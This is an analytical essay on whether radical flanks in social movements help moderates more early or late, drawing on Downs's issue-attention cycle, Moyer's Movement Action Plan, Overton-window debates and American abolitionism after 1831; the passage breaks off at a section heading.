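# Do Radical Flanks Help More Early or Late? The Issue-Attention Cycle, Movement Stages and AI Safety Activism

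## Radical flanks, the issue-attention cycle and the life cycle of movements

A radical flank is the part of a social movement that outsiders regard as more extreme than the rest in its aims or tactics. The moderates are the groups that outsiders regard as more legitimate, and they work through accepted channels such as lobbying, lawsuits, expert testimony and marches with a police permit. Since the 1970s, sociologists and political scientists have studied how radicals affect moderates. The trouble radicals make sometimes brings moderates money, allies or a hearing, and sometimes makes them lose these things. The outcome probably depends on many things, including how strong the government is, how sharply the public is divided over the issue, and timing. Some people think a radical flank helps most when an issue is new and obscure, while others think it helps most near the end, when someone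 in power is ready to settle.

The disagreement is hard to judge because "early" and "late" can refer to the public's interest in a problem, the growth of the organizations that campaign on it, or the state of talks with a government or a company. Often, a movement is at an early stage in one of these respects and a late stage in another.

### What a radical flank is

Jo Freeman, a political scientist who had edited an early national newsletter of the American women's liberation movement, introduced the term "radical flank" in her 1975 book *The Politics of Women's Liberation*. She applied it to the more revolutionary women's groups, "against which other feminist organizations and individuals could appear respectable." In this account, an organization can seem more respectable without changing its program because people now compare it with more radical groups.

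The sociologist Herbert Haines made the idea a subject of systematic study. His 1988 book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, argued against the common belief that Black militants had mostly harmed the civil rights movement by provoking a white backlash. According to *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), he tested this argument by examining the outside funding that civil rights organizations received. His later encyclopedia entry, *Radical Flank Effects*, defines these effects as interactive processes among radicals, moderates and third parties outside the movement that end in harm or benefit to the moderates' reputation and effectiveness. A flank effect occurs when a third party, such as a legislator, a foundation officer or a newspaper reader, sees the radicals and then treats the moderates differently. If nobody outside the movement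 reacts, there is no flank effect in this sense, even if the groups quarrel bitterly with each other.

A positive radical flank effect is a gain in the moderates' support, money, access or concessions that the radicals cause, and a negative one is a loss that they cause. A scandal or a war may strengthen both groups at once, in which case the radicals did not cause the moderates' gain.

Chenoweth and Schock (2015), who study movements that oppose a government while an armed group also fights it, draw on earlier research to list the main ways radicals can have a positive effect. Radicals can make moderates seem less threatening to elites, bring them support from the public or third parties, or create a political crisis that the authorities end on terms favorable to the moderates. Commercial campaigns can create a similar crisis on a smaller scale. When the Rainforest Action Network threatened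 the office-supply chain Staples with protests over recycled paper, Staples sought help from the Environmental Defense Fund, a more moderate group. Some scholars add protection, arguing that limited armed self-defense has shielded activists from worse violence. In Louisiana in 1964, the Deacons for Defense and Justice, an armed Black self-defense group, guarded a local chapter of the Congress of Racial Equality, which was itself pacifist.

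When radical flanks hurt a movement, it is mostly because outsiders don't distinguish its radicals from its moderates, and the radicals' bad reputation spreads to everyone. Opponents have an interest in encouraging this confusion, and the more polarized the issue, the easier this is. Violence also gives governments an excuse to repress groups that had no part in it.

A radical flank can help moderate organizations without helping their cause. In a paper on the women's movement, Freeman (1975) complained that sociologists often confuse a movement organization with the movement itself, and so judge the movement's goals and success by those of the organization. The same warning applies to flank effects. An organization may double its donations in a year when its bill dies in committee. By the definition above, that could be a positive flank effect, even though the people the bill was meant to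 protect would still lack its protection.

### "Radical" is a judgment by outsiders

Haines classes a group as radical or moderate according to how much legitimacy the relevant outside audiences grant to its objectives, rhetoric and tactics. A group's label can therefore change while its behavior stays the same, because its audience has changed or a more radical group has appeared. A group can also be radical to one audience and moderate to another at the same time. Freeman doubted such labels even before she coined her own. She wrote in *The Women's Liberation Movement* (1971) that "reformist" and "radical" are convenient terms that fit people's preconceived notions. These terms may be a poor guide to what a group wants.

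A group can be more radical than its movement's center in several ways. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, distinguishes tactics, political demands, and a looser bundle of beliefs, choice of words and openness to compromise. A group can be radical in one of these and moderate in another. It might call for the complete abolition of an industry but only write polite letters. Another group might use civil disobedience, which is open, nonviolent lawbreaking as protest, to press a demand that half the legislature already supports. Both could count as part of the radical flank, but there is little reason to expect audiences to respond to them in the same way.

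The literature on radical flanks covers a similarly wide range of radicalism. Chenoweth and Schock study armed struggle alongside a mass nonviolent campaign. In two experiments, Dasch and colleagues gave participants invented newspaper articles about a protest movement that was wholly nonviolent, wholly violent, or mixed. One experiment concerned a dispute over sustainable catering at a British university (485 participants) and the other an American campaign against fracking (455). McCammon, Bergner and Arch (2015), in *Are You One of Those Women?*, study conflict among organized women in Texas who sought an Equal Legal Rights Amendment between the late 1950s and the early 1970s, and conclude that such conflict can help activists by fueling a radical flank effect. A finding about guerrillas is weak evidence about a group that is radical only in its demands, so any claim about timing needs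 to specify which kind of radicalism it concerns.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The best-known account of how public attention to an issue rises and fades is *Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972). The economist Anthony Downs wrote it when Americans had rather suddenly become interested in pollution, and he wanted to know how long the interest would last. He argued that a problem generally leaps into prominence, stays there briefly and then fades from the center of attention while still largely unsolved. He attributed this pattern less to changes in real conditions than to a regular cycle of growing interest followed by boredom, which he traced to the nature of certain problems and the way the mass media deal with the public. The cycle has five stages, which vary in length but almost always come in the same order.

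In the *pre-problem stage*, a bad condition exists but the public has not noticed it, though some experts or interest groups may already be alarmed. Conditions are usually worse at this stage than when the public later takes an interest. Downs's examples were racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States.

The next stage is *alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm*. A dramatic series of events makes the public aware of the problem and frightened by it, as in Downs's example of the riots of 1965 to 1967 in Black city neighborhoods. The euphoria is the public's confidence that society can solve the problem soon, which arises partly because Americans press their politicians to claim that every problem has a solution. Downs connected this confidence with a national habit of treating obstacles to progress as lying outside the structure of society, so that enough effort will remove them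 without any fundamental change to that structure.

The third stage is *realizing the cost of significant progress*. People gradually see that solving the problem would require a great deal of money and major sacrifices by large groups. They also see that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit some people, often millions. Cars cause congestion and much of the smog, but they also let their owners go where they like. Downs also gave the harder example of housing, where many upper-middle-class white Americans valued living apart from the poor and from Black people, so equal access to the suburbs would take away something they wanted to keep. Technology can sometimes avoid such conflicts, and Americans tend at first to assume that it will, but Downs thought the most pressing social problems usually involve one group exploiting another or keeping something from it.

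This passes almost imperceptibly into the *gradual decline of intense public interest*. Some people become discouraged, others feel threatened by the subject and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. Most feel some mixture of these. By then another issue is usually entering its own period of alarmed discovery, and it draws attention because it is new.

In the *post-problem stage* the issue enters what Downs called a prolonged limbo, with less attention and occasional brief returns of interest. But it isn't back where it started. Governments may have created agencies, programs and policies while interest was high, and these almost always persist and often have some effect after the public has moved on. The War on Poverty, for example, produced the Office of Economic Opportunity in its early stages. When Downs wrote, poverty had faded as a central issue, but the Office was still running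 programs. Many of them had done well, though with far less money than a decisive reduction in poverty would have needed. An issue that has been through the cycle also gets more attention on average than one the public has never discovered, and parts of it can become attached to whatever problem comes next.

Downs did not think that every problem goes through this cycle. Those that do generally share three characteristics to some degree. First, the people who suffer from the problem are a minority, usually less than 15 percent of the population, so most people are not continually reminded of it by their own experience. Second, the suffering results from arrangements that significantly benefit a majority or a powerful minority. For example, car owners and the highway lobby benefited from rules that kept motor-fuel taxes from paying for public transport. Third, the problem is not, or is no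 longer, intrinsically exciting. Riots on the evening news held people's attention, but interest in their causes dropped sharply when the riots stopped or television showed them less intensively. This third characteristic matters because, as Downs says in a passage quoted in Simonpoli's student guide to the article, much of the public consumes news as a form of entertainment, so a dull problem has trouble holding their attention.

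Some gaps in Downs's model matter for radical flanks. He based it on his own impressions and did not measure attention. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985), which later tested the model against changes in American federal agencies, points out that Downs never makes clear whether the public realizes the cost before or after the government acts. Often the cost shows only once a law has passed and officials try to carry it out. In that case, early enthusiasm has already led to new agencies by the time interest falls, and these do not dissolve themselves. A campaigner who comes to the issue late finds officials assigned to the problem, clients who may have a right to be consulted, and general acceptance that the government should deal with it. One who arrived in the pre-problem stage would have had to establish all of that first.

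Downs also describes only attention. Gupta (2015), in a chapter on Downs's article, notes that holding an opinion on an issue differs from paying attention to it. Salience is the usual word for how important people consider an issue compared with others. A blockade could raise an issue's salience and in the same week turn opinion against the people who staged it. Organized movements have no real place in the five stages, beyond the interest groups who are alarmed before everyone else. The riots in Downs's example were hardly the planned tactic of a flank, but they were disruptive, and in his account they started the second stage. If disorder can move an issue from obscurity to alarm, then attention partly depends on what radicals do, and one cannot treat the stage as fixed when considering when they should act.

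### The life cycle of movements

Sociologists have an older family of models that focus more on the movement than on the public's interest. Around the middle of the twentieth century, the American sociologist Herbert Blumer set out four stages: social unrest, popular excitement, formalization and institutionalization. Each stage suits a different kind of leader. Agitators do well while people are restless without a clear aim, and prophets and reformers do well in the excitement stage, when people have one. Formalization, when the movement acquires rules, policies and a division of labor, calls for someone more like a statesman, and institutionalization calls for an administrator.

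Armand Mauss, in *Social Problems as Social Movements* (1975), carried the story on to the end. His sequence runs as follows:

1. Incipiency: a concerned public exists but has no organization and little coordination.
2. Coalescence: people form groups and alliances, often because the authorities have disappointed them.
3. Institutionalization: the movement has established organizations, and government deals with it through routine channels.
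4. Fragmentation: partial success or co-option divides the members, some of whom are satisfied while others think that the leaders have sold out.
5. Demise: the movement ceases to exist as such, whether or not it got what it wanted.

Institutionalization means that a movement group gains paid staff, steady funds and regular access to decision-makers, and it need not involve decay. *The Feminist Movement in the 20th Century*, an encyclopedia article, describes the American feminist movement in its third decade of mobilization as mature, because many of its early organizations had developed regular dealings with the people and groups around them. The movement was still growing, but it put less energy into founding new groups and more into finishing what it had started. Mauss's fourth stage has the most obvious bearing on radical flanks, because one would expect splinters to form then, after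 the moderates have become established. Splinters are new groups founded by people who have left an existing group or been expelled from it.

These models share a weakness, which is that they are based largely on looking back at movements that had already run their course. A movement's coalescence stage is easy to identify once institutionalization has followed. Many groups of worried people never coalesce, and from inside they would look much like an incipient movement. The American activist Bill Moyer nevertheless built a practical tool on this sort of scheme. His Movement Action Plan, from the late 1970s, has eight stages and is meant to help activists choose tactics that suit the stage they are in. "Take off", the burst of protest and publicity, is only the fourth stage. A perception of failure follows, and then come majority public opinion and success. In the months after a peak, an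 activist who trusted Downs would conclude from the falling coverage that the best chance had passed, while one who trusted Moyer would expect most of the gains still to come.

The protest cycle is different again because it involves many movements at once. It is a period in which protest spreads across groups and places, peaks and then declines. Sidney Tarrow, the political scientist most closely associated with the idea, holds that such periods can end in reform, repression or occasionally revolution. A movement can begin at the height of a protest cycle and so still be young when protest overall starts to decline.

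### Three senses of "early" and "late"

Downs's model describes how public attention changes over time, and the life-cycle models describe how a movement's organization changes. Many arguments about radical flanks also depend on whether there is anyone to make a deal with, which neither Downs nor the life-cycle writers tracked.

| Sense | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Attention stage | Hardly anyone beyond experts and interest groups has noticed the problem | Public interest has peaked and is falling, or has already faded |
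| Organizational stage | Moderate organizations do not exist yet, or are small and poor | Moderate organizations have paid staff, steady funds and regular access |
| Bargaining stage | Nobody with power to decide is negotiating with moderates or ready to | A government, legislature or company is negotiating with moderates or ready to |

The peak of attention is neither clearly early nor clearly late. Writers who compare it with the years of obscurity before it tend to call it late, while those who compare it with the decline after it tend to call it early. This explains some of their apparent disagreement.

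Attention, organizations and bargaining also change in different ways. Attention to an issue can jump in a week and fall again within months, and this can happen more than once. Organizations take years to build and seldom vanish quickly. Bargaining depends on who holds particular offices, so an election or a resignation can send it back to the start even if nothing else changes.

Suppose that a dry-cleaning solvent damages workers' nerves. A medical charity with forty staff has campaigned against it for thirty years, but the newspapers rarely mention it and most people have not heard of it. This spring the health minister, who wants a quiet success, invites the charity to help draft a ban. In the same month, members of a new group chain themselves to the gates of the largest manufacturer. Their protest comes early in the cycle of public attention but late in the movement's organization and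 its bargaining with government. If the ban passes and the protest helped, people who think radicals help more early can cite the case because the protest came before the headlines. People who think radicals help more late can also cite it, because the charity was there to take the credit and the minister was ready to deal. If the minister takes fright and withdraws the invitation, both sides can say the protest came at the wrong time. Neither theory can be tested until its supporters specify whether "early" and "late" refer to attention, organization or bargaining.

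### The question and four answers

There are four main views on when in an issue's life a radical flank helps the moderates and when it hurts them.

- Early: radicals help most while an issue is obscure and moderate organizations are weak or absent, because they force the public to notice it and make room for milder demands.
- Late: radicals help most once established moderates exist and someone in power is ready to bargain, because only then can anyone turn the pressure into money, access or law.
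- Timed to events: the stage matters less than whether radicals are ready when a focusing event, such as an accident, draws attention to the problem, or when a policy window makes a decision unusually possible for a limited time.
- Not a matter of choice: radical flanks grow out of splits in established organizations and the decline of protest cycles, so nobody is in a position to decide when they will appear.

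## The view that radicals help most early

People who think radicals help most early usually mean before the issue has much public attention and before the movement is well organized. They argue that moderates can achieve little at that point. A lobbyist for an unknown cause is asking a legislator to spend time on something no voter has mentioned, and a lawsuit can run for years without press coverage. Radicals can act without being invited, and a few dozen people are enough to block a gate. Once the issue is in the newspapers and moderates have offices and donors, another blockade probably adds less.

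Chenoweth and Schock cite historians who found a similar pattern in American labor history, where collective bargaining and the eight-hour day became negotiable only after more radical socialist labor organizations had mobilized in the early twentieth century. This was early in the bargaining, but the movement was already established. The American Federation of Labor, the main moderate body, had existed since 1886 and was ready to benefit.

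The stronger claim, that radicals help even before such bodies exist, relies on three mechanisms, each of which could work without the others. Conflict gets a hidden problem into the news, an extreme demand makes milder ones look reasonable, and committed radicals recruit and train people who go on to found moderate groups.

### Moyer's stages

*The Movement Action Plan* (Moyer, 1987) gives the most detailed activist account of the years before an issue becomes public. Moyer drafted it overnight in 1978 for a group of anti-nuclear organizers who believed they had failed. He estimated the share of the public that opposes existing policy at each stage, but gave little evidence for most of the figures.

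| Stage | What happens | Public opposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Normal times | The problem exists but gets little notice | 10–15% |
| 2. Proving the failure of institutions | Opponents try hearings and lawsuits, and mostly lose | Rising to 20% |
| 3. Ripening conditions | New local groups form and hold small protests | 30% |
| 4. Take-off | A shocking event and a wave of nonviolent protest make the problem a public issue | 30% to 50% |
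| 5. Crisis of powerlessness | Many activists think they have failed, and drop out | About 50% |
| 6. Majority support | Opponents win over most of the public and return to ordinary channels | 65%, later up to 85% |

The fifth stage happens at the same time as the sixth, and success comes in the seventh. A movement with several demands can be at a different stage for each of them.

Moyer supports the early view only in part. His first stage already includes professional opposition organizations, with boards, staff and national offices, which get little done because they lack public support. It also includes small groups that hold demonstrations and occasionally use civil disobedience. He admired these groups as "a shining moral light in the darkness" but thought they were ineffective at winning their demands. Civil disobedience becomes powerful in his fourth stage, after the professional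 organizations have spent years showing that the ordinary channels don't work. This stage comes early in the public's attention to the issue but fairly late in the movement's organizational development. Moyer also wanted strict nonviolence, and thought that "militant" actions always did more harm than good.

### Conflict as news

This mechanism starts with a confrontation that reporters want to cover. For it to work, they must also cover the underlying problem, because readers learn nothing they could act on from a story only about the arrests.

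Moyer's main example is Seabrook, New Hampshire, where in 1977 the police arrested 1,414 members of the Clamshell Alliance, an anti-nuclear group, for occupying the site of a planned reactor. They spent about twelve days in custody, and national reporters interviewed them daily. By Moyer's figures, opposition to nuclear power rose from about 30 percent before the arrests to about 50 percent in 1978. But by his own account, the industry was already in trouble. Utilities had ordered more than 25 reactors a year in the early 1970s, but in 1975 and 1976 together they ordered six and canceled over twenty. Missouri voters had also decided, by two to one, that utilities could no longer charge customers for reactors still under construction. The decline in orders came before the arrests, so the arrests can't explain it, though they may well explain why the public noticed nuclear power.

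*Making their Mark* (Wouters and Lefevere, 2023) tested the link between protest and news on a much larger scale. It compared how much attention the news gave each protest's issue before and after the event, for 1,277 protests in Brussels that Belgian television covered between 2003 and 2019. The early view depends on protests starting a rise in attention from nothing. Most of these protests were followed by no significant rise, and a rise was more likely when attention was already growing. Earlier news coverage of the issue mattered more than features of the protest, such as turnout. The sample mixes ordinary marches with radical action, so it isn't a direct test of radical flanks. It also includes only protests that got on television, and getting on television is the step where an unknown group is most likely to fail.

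Small, unknown radical groups can attract brief coverage, but they also lack the crowds that sustain it. Jennings and Saunders studied 48 large demonstrations in nine countries and found that violence could increase coverage for a short time, while size sustained it for longer.

More disruption also doesn't reliably bring more coverage. In April 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil blocked so many oil terminals that, according to Grist, one in three gas stations in southern England had to close. The rest of the world took little notice until two members threw soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* that October. Readers of that story already knew what climate change was. If the protest had been about something unfamiliar, such as a dry-cleaning solvent, reporters would have had to explain the issue, and many readers would have stopped before reaching the explanation.

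### Extreme demands and the Overton window

In the second mechanism, a demand that goes well beyond what anyone else is asking for makes a milder version seem reasonable. People often explain this with the "Overton window", an idea of Joseph Overton, who worked at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. The center defines the window as the range of policies that politicians can realistically support at a given time because a large part of society considers them legitimate.

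The radio program On the Media's *How Fringe Ideas Become Policy* includes the broadcaster Rachel Maddow's account of the popular version of the Overton window: once someone has floated an extreme idea, "slightly less nuts positions will start to look acceptable and moderate by comparison." Joseph Lehman, the center's president, calls this a misunderstanding. Overton wanted to show donors what a think tank was for, and he argued that legislators mostly ratify what the public already accepts. So the existence of a window doesn't show that extreme demands move it. Sean McElwee, an activist who campaigned to abolish the American immigration enforcement agency ICE, held the popular version. He planned to add a further demand, such as reparations for detainees, whenever the last one became mainstream. He also thought talk wasn't enough, because "if you don't have people yelling in the streets,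 people won't take it seriously."

The best evidence in these sources that the mechanism works comes from climate politics. In 2012 the writer Bill McKibben and his organization 350.org called fossil-fuel companies a public enemy and urged universities to sell their shares in them. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman used software to trace topics through 42,000 news articles from 2011 to 2015. The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate* reports that as divestment spread through the news, milder ideas that had been marginal, such as a carbon tax, gained ground. In the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*, Hoffman concluded that radicals "can shift the entire ecology of a debate." There seems to be a limit, since Naomi Klein's more sweeping attack on capitalism had far less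 effect. The method also can't easily separate what the campaign caused from what was happening anyway.

Even if the campaign did cause the shift, it is poor evidence for acting early. Climate change was already well known in 2012, and other activists were already arguing for controls on carbon. A well-known remark by Russell Train, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency in the 1970s, is poor evidence for the same reason. He thanked God for the combative environmentalist David Brower, because "he makes it so easy for the rest of us to be reasonable." Train was already in office, and there were already moderates who could benefit.

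Radicals cannot make moderates look better by contrast until there are moderates, which is a serious problem for the view that radicals help most early. Attention usually fades faster than organizations grow, so when moderates do appear, the contrast will work only if the radicals are still active or people still remember what they demanded. In the meantime, a politician might take up the middle position, which would help the cause without helping any moderate group.

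Opponents can use the gap as well. *Don't Let Tucker Carlson Shift the Overton Window on Police Reform* (2021), a post on the legal blog Dorf on Law, says that in the summer of 2020 the demand to "defund" the police made reform the middle position between defunding and merely removing bad officers. It argues that by the following April, right-wing reaction to the conviction of the police officer Derek Chauvin might have shifted the range of acceptable positions again. If so, a moderate group founded that spring would have faced a different middle position.

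### Recruits who found other groups

Delay is not a problem for the third mechanism, which is supposed to take years. People willing to risk arrest join a radical group, learn to organize, and later set up a more moderate one. Because this requires no existing moderates and little publicity, it is probably the most promising of the three mechanisms for a very obscure issue.

Moyer thought that in the third stage a few people supply new local groups with information, training and contacts. He reported that hundreds of new anti-nuclear groups started within months of the Seabrook arrests, but these were direct-action groups, and many soon tried to occupy their own local plants. By 1987 professional organizations and local groups were doing much of the work through courts, state utility commissions and referendums. Some of those local groups may have descended from the earlier ones, but Moyer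 didn't trace them. He wrote that many activists burned out, that others moved to the campaigns for a nuclear freeze or against intervention in Central America, and that the nonviolence trainers "virtually disappear" in the majority stage because they lack the skills it needs.

Clamshell took its method from a site occupation by 25,000 people at Wyhl in Germany, but it also needed recruits. The end of the Vietnam War in 1975 had left experienced antiwar activists free to join a new movement. A cause without such a supply of people might gain much less from the same tactics.

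Individuals sometimes move from radical action to more conventional work. According to InfluenceWatch, James Ozden worked with Extinction Rebellion and Animal Rebellion before founding Social Change Lab, which researches protest, in 2021. Only a count of founders across many organizations could show whether he is typical.

### The first group the public meets

Someone who knows of only one group working on a problem has nothing to compare it with. If that group's members glue themselves to a road, this person may come to identify the cause with them. A moderate who turns up two years later then has to start by explaining that she isn't one of them. In that case the early radicals would have made her work harder, when according to the contrast argument they should have made it easier.

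Research on better-known causes gives some reason to worry. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Nittle, 2021) describes a trade-off in which extreme actions draw attention to a cause but erode support for it. Vandeweerdt (2025) found that disruptive climate protest made the issue more salient but also caused a small backlash. Social Change Lab found that radical tactics can increase support for moderate organizations, but suggested that this may work best in large movements, where people can easily tell the factions apart. Moderates can also limit the damage by disowning the radicals, which is impossible in a movement that has no moderates. Chenoweth and Schock cite a study which found that moderates in the American anti-abortion movement could benefit from extreme rhetoric but had to distance themselves from violence.

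Defenders of early action reasonably reply that an unknown cause has very little reputation to lose. If nineteen people in twenty have never heard of a problem, it may be worth annoying some of them to get it noticed.

A survey of 120 academics who study protest gives this reply some support. Social Change Lab's *An expert survey on social movements and protest* reports that 48 percent thought disruption at least somewhat effective for a cause with low awareness and low support, such as farmed animals, while 42 percent thought it at least somewhat ineffective. For well-known causes with low support, such as opposition to vaccines, the share who thought it effective was 30 percent, according to Apollo Academic Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023). The experts therefore thought disruption more promising for unpopular causes when few people knew about them. The share was highest, at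 69 percent, for causes that are both well known and popular, such as climate change. These are opinions, though, and the examples differ in more than public awareness. Academics may rate the prospects of anti-vaccine protest low because they think the cause is wrong.

The reply works less well when an obscure cause already has supporters. A problem unknown to the public may be familiar to a dozen civil servants, some scientists and two or three donors, and the cause may depend on them entirely. It has a reputation with them, which a blockade can damage. Other obscure causes have sympathy that nobody has yet drawn on. The survey's example of low awareness with high support was traffic safety, and a road safety campaigner who blocked an ambulance would waste that goodwill.

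A bad first impression does the radicals little immediate harm, because most of the harm falls on groups that don't exist yet and can't object. Opponents may organize before those groups form. For this reason, one of the academics called awareness "a double-edged sword." The reply is therefore most convincing for a cause with neither hidden supporters nor allies in office.

### Where and when moderate groups should appear

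If the early view is right, moderate groups should appear after radical action, and more often in the places it reached than in similar places it didn't. Their founders should include people who took part in the radical group or first heard of the problem because of it. Seabrook fits this only loosely, because residents near many reactor sites had formed groups and contested licenses in the early 1970s, well before the mass arrests.

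Radicals tend to go where they expect a welcome, so a town that founds a moderate society after a radical speaker's visit might have founded one anyway. A better comparison would use places that radicals reached or missed for reasons unrelated to local opinion, such as the route of a railway or a storm that canceled a meeting. It would also have to count groups founded to oppose the cause. American abolitionism is a good case to study because William Lloyd Garrison began demanding immediate emancipation in his newspaper in 1831, before most of the country's abolitionist societies existed.

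## Garrison and the American abolitionists after 1831

William Lloyd Garrison, a 25-year-old printer, published the first issue of *The Liberator* in Boston on January 1, 1831. He published it weekly until the end of 1865 and used it to promote immediatism, the demand that slaveholders free their slaves at once, without payment to the owners or removal of the freed people to Africa. The idea came from evangelical religion. Revivalist preachers called for immediate repentance, and *Moral Minority* (Schwarz, 1998) explains that immediatists applied the same logic to slavery, which they saw as a sin that slaveholders had to stop immediately.

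The demand for "immediate" emancipation was at first less strict than it sounds. Duberman (1968) points out that some early immediatists, including Garrison, would have considered an apprenticeship for freed slaves as long as emancipation began right away. They rejected such stages only later.

Garrison's demands and writing were radical, but his tactics were much less so. He was a pacifist who mostly published, lectured and organized societies. The British suffragettes, by contrast, wanted the same vote as the moderates but used radical methods. Garrison's career is therefore better evidence about extreme demands than about civil disobedience.

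### The moderates who came first

American antislavery already had a moderate wing more than fifty years old in 1831, so it does not fit the boldest version of the early view, in which radicals act before any moderates exist. The Pennsylvania Abolition Society dated from 1775 and its New York counterpart from 1785. The historian Sean Wilentz, reviewing Paul Polgar's *Standard-Bearers of Equality* in The New York Review of Books, writes that these societies recruited eminent members such as Benjamin Franklin and Alexander Hamilton, admitted only whites, and avoided passionate language. Between 1784 and 1801 their lawyers won freedom for at least three hundred people. They also lobbied for gradual emancipation laws and for the enforcement of existing ones. Pennsylvania's law of 1780, the first of its kind, freed the children of enslaved mothers, but only after a long term of indentured service.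 New York passed a gradual law in 1799, and in 1817 another that freed everyone still enslaved there as of 1827.

By 1830 these societies were struggling, and a different kind of moderate group, the American Colonization Society, had overtaken them. Henry Clay, Andrew Jackson and others founded it in 1816 to send free Black people abroad. Some of its supporters hoped this would speed up emancipation, while others mainly wanted free Black people gone. Schwarz adds that a third group, including James Madison, favored equality in principle but thought white prejudice would never allow it. The plan was hopeless as a way to end slavery. According to the historian Orville Vernon Burton, about eight hundred people emigrated to Liberia in 1832, the peak year. The country had about two million slaves, so at that rate removing them would have taken 2,500 years, even if no more children had been born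 into slavery.

Organizationally, then, Garrison was early only among white abolitionists who demanded immediate emancipation. Antislavery organizations were already old, and some were dying. Public attention wasn't clearly at an early stage either. The dispute over admitting Missouri as a slave state had made slavery a national crisis from 1819 to 1821, and frightened politicians then built a party system that kept the subject out of national debate. In Downs's terms, the issue had already been through at least one period of alarm. Bargaining had hardly started in the South but was nearly over in the North, where every state had ended slavery or begun to. Most abolitionists accepted that the Constitution barred Congress from abolishing slavery inside a state, so even a sympathetic Congress could have offered them only part of what they wanted.

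Black abolitionists were immediatists before Garrison, rejecting both gradualism and colonization. In 1827 Black New Yorkers started *Freedom's Journal*, which published sustained criticism of slavery, and in 1829 David Walker called for uncompromising resistance in his *Appeal to the Coloured Citizens of the World*. EBSCO's *American Anti-Slavery Society* counts fifty Black antislavery societies by 1830. Garrison had briefly accepted a form of colonization, until Black activists in Boston and the Philadelphia leader James Forten talked him out of it. If immediatism spread further among white Northerners after 1831 than before, one reason may be that they were more willing to listen to a white editor, which is unrelated to the stage of the issue.

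### From *The Liberator* to the gag rule

Garrison's supporters founded the New England Anti-Slavery Society in 1832. In December 1833 he joined Theodore Weld, an evangelical organizer, and about sixty others to set up the American Anti-Slavery Society. Arthur and Lewis Tappan, wealthy New York silk merchants, gave it money. According to *Selling Antislavery*, the society resembled a modern business enterprise, with an executive committee in New York, a range of printed products and a system for distributing them. Weld organized a group of traveling agents known as the Seventy. In 1837 an antislavery newspaper, *The Philanthropist*, calculated that about one new society was forming every day. The historian Louis Filler puts the total at about 1,350 societies by 1838, with perhaps 250,000 members. By comparison, the Pennsylvania Abolition Society had enrolled roughly 1,200 people in its entire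 history up to 1840.

Most of this very fast growth was in the radical flank. The new societies were largely branches of an immediatist organization, and most Northerners regarded them as extreme, so they can't count as moderate groups that radicals had made possible.

Opponents also reacted quickly. In the summer of 1835 the society mailed large quantities of antislavery papers to prominent white Southerners. A crowd in Charleston took the sacks from the post office and burned the papers. The postmaster general let local postmasters withhold such mail. That October a Boston mob tied a rope around Garrison and dragged him through the streets until the mayor's men rescued him and put him in jail for the night. In 1837 a mob in Illinois killed Elijah Lovejoy, an abolitionist editor.

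The society also petitioned Congress, mostly for measures Congress had the power to take, such as ending slavery in the District of Columbia or refusing to admit Texas. *Gag Rule*, a federal government history page, puts the number of petitions at 130,000 in a single year. In May 1836 the House of Representatives resolved to set aside all petitions about slavery without reading or debating them. Northern Democrats supported this "gag rule" because they thought the petitions threatened the Union, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Gag Rule in Congress*. In 1840 the House refused even to receive them, according to DocsTeach's *Gag Rule*.

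Former president John Quincy Adams led the opposition until the House repealed the gag rule in 1844. He denied being an abolitionist and based his argument on the right to petition. A 1999 review of Henry Mayer's biography of Garrison in The New York Review of Books suggests that this dispute may have been the real turning point in Northern opinion. People who cared little about slaves could still resent Southerners deciding what Congress was allowed to discuss.

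The petition fight is probably the clearest positive radical flank effect in this history. Adams worked inside Congress, and he gained enormous prestige from a conflict that immediatists had started. He gained it because the abolitionists' opponents overreacted and gave him a more popular cause to defend, not because he seemed mild next to Garrison. If the House had quietly sent the petitions to a committee that never met, he might have had little to fight about. Petitioning was also an accepted channel, so the radicals in this case helped moderates by using a moderate method.

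### What predicted new societies

In *Antislavery in America*, King and Haveman (2008) studied the founding of antislavery societies from 1790 to 1840, including both the old gradualist societies and the immediatist ones. They found that the growth of magazines led to more foundings, and concluded that media development caused antislavery organizations to grow and did not merely accompany their growth. Churches whose theology focused on life in this world supported abolitionist organizing, while those concerned mainly with heaven undermined it.

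These results make Garrison's personal role look smaller. An equally fierce editor in 1790 would have had far fewer magazines to carry his ideas and might have founded few societies. Abolitionists of the 1830s could draw on a print network and sympathetic churches, neither of which they had created alone. But magazines could also spread gradualist arguments, and the finding does not show whether those would have drawn as many people to meetings. It also covers years when most new societies were immediatist, and it ends in 1840, just as some abolitionists were turning to elections. It is therefore better evidence of how a radical flank grows than of how it affects moderates.

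### The split of 1840 and the antislavery parties

By the late 1830s Garrison had added other causes to abolition. He wanted women to take an equal part in the movement, rejected all use of force, and told abolitionists to stay out of electoral politics because it would corrupt them. Many of his allies thought these causes would drive away people who opposed slavery but didn't share his other views. At its May 1840 meeting, the American Anti-Slavery Society put a woman, Abby Kelley, on its business committee, and Lewis Tappan and others walked out and founded a rival society. The same year, abolitionists who wanted to run candidates formed the Liberty Party, which Garrison denounced. Burton writes that the two factions fought each other as bitterly as they fought slavery.

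The Liberty Party was the first of three parties to contest presidential elections on the issue.

| Election | Party and candidate | Main demand about slavery | Share of popular vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | Liberty, James Birney | End federal support for slavery | 0.3% |
| 1844 | Liberty, James Birney | The same | 2% |
| 1848 | Free Soil, Martin Van Buren | Keep slavery out of the western territories | 10% |
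| 1852 | Free Soil, John Hale | The same | 5% |
| 1856 | Republican, John Frémont | The same | 33% |
| 1860 | Republican, Abraham Lincoln | The same | 40% |

The biggest increase came between 1852 and 1856, though the main demand did not change. In 1854, Congress passed the Kansas-Nebraska Act, which opened the way for slavery in territory where an earlier compromise had banned it. The Whigs, one of the two major parties, also fell apart during those years. Garrison had been publishing for more than twenty years by then.

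### Whether Garrison created a moderate wing

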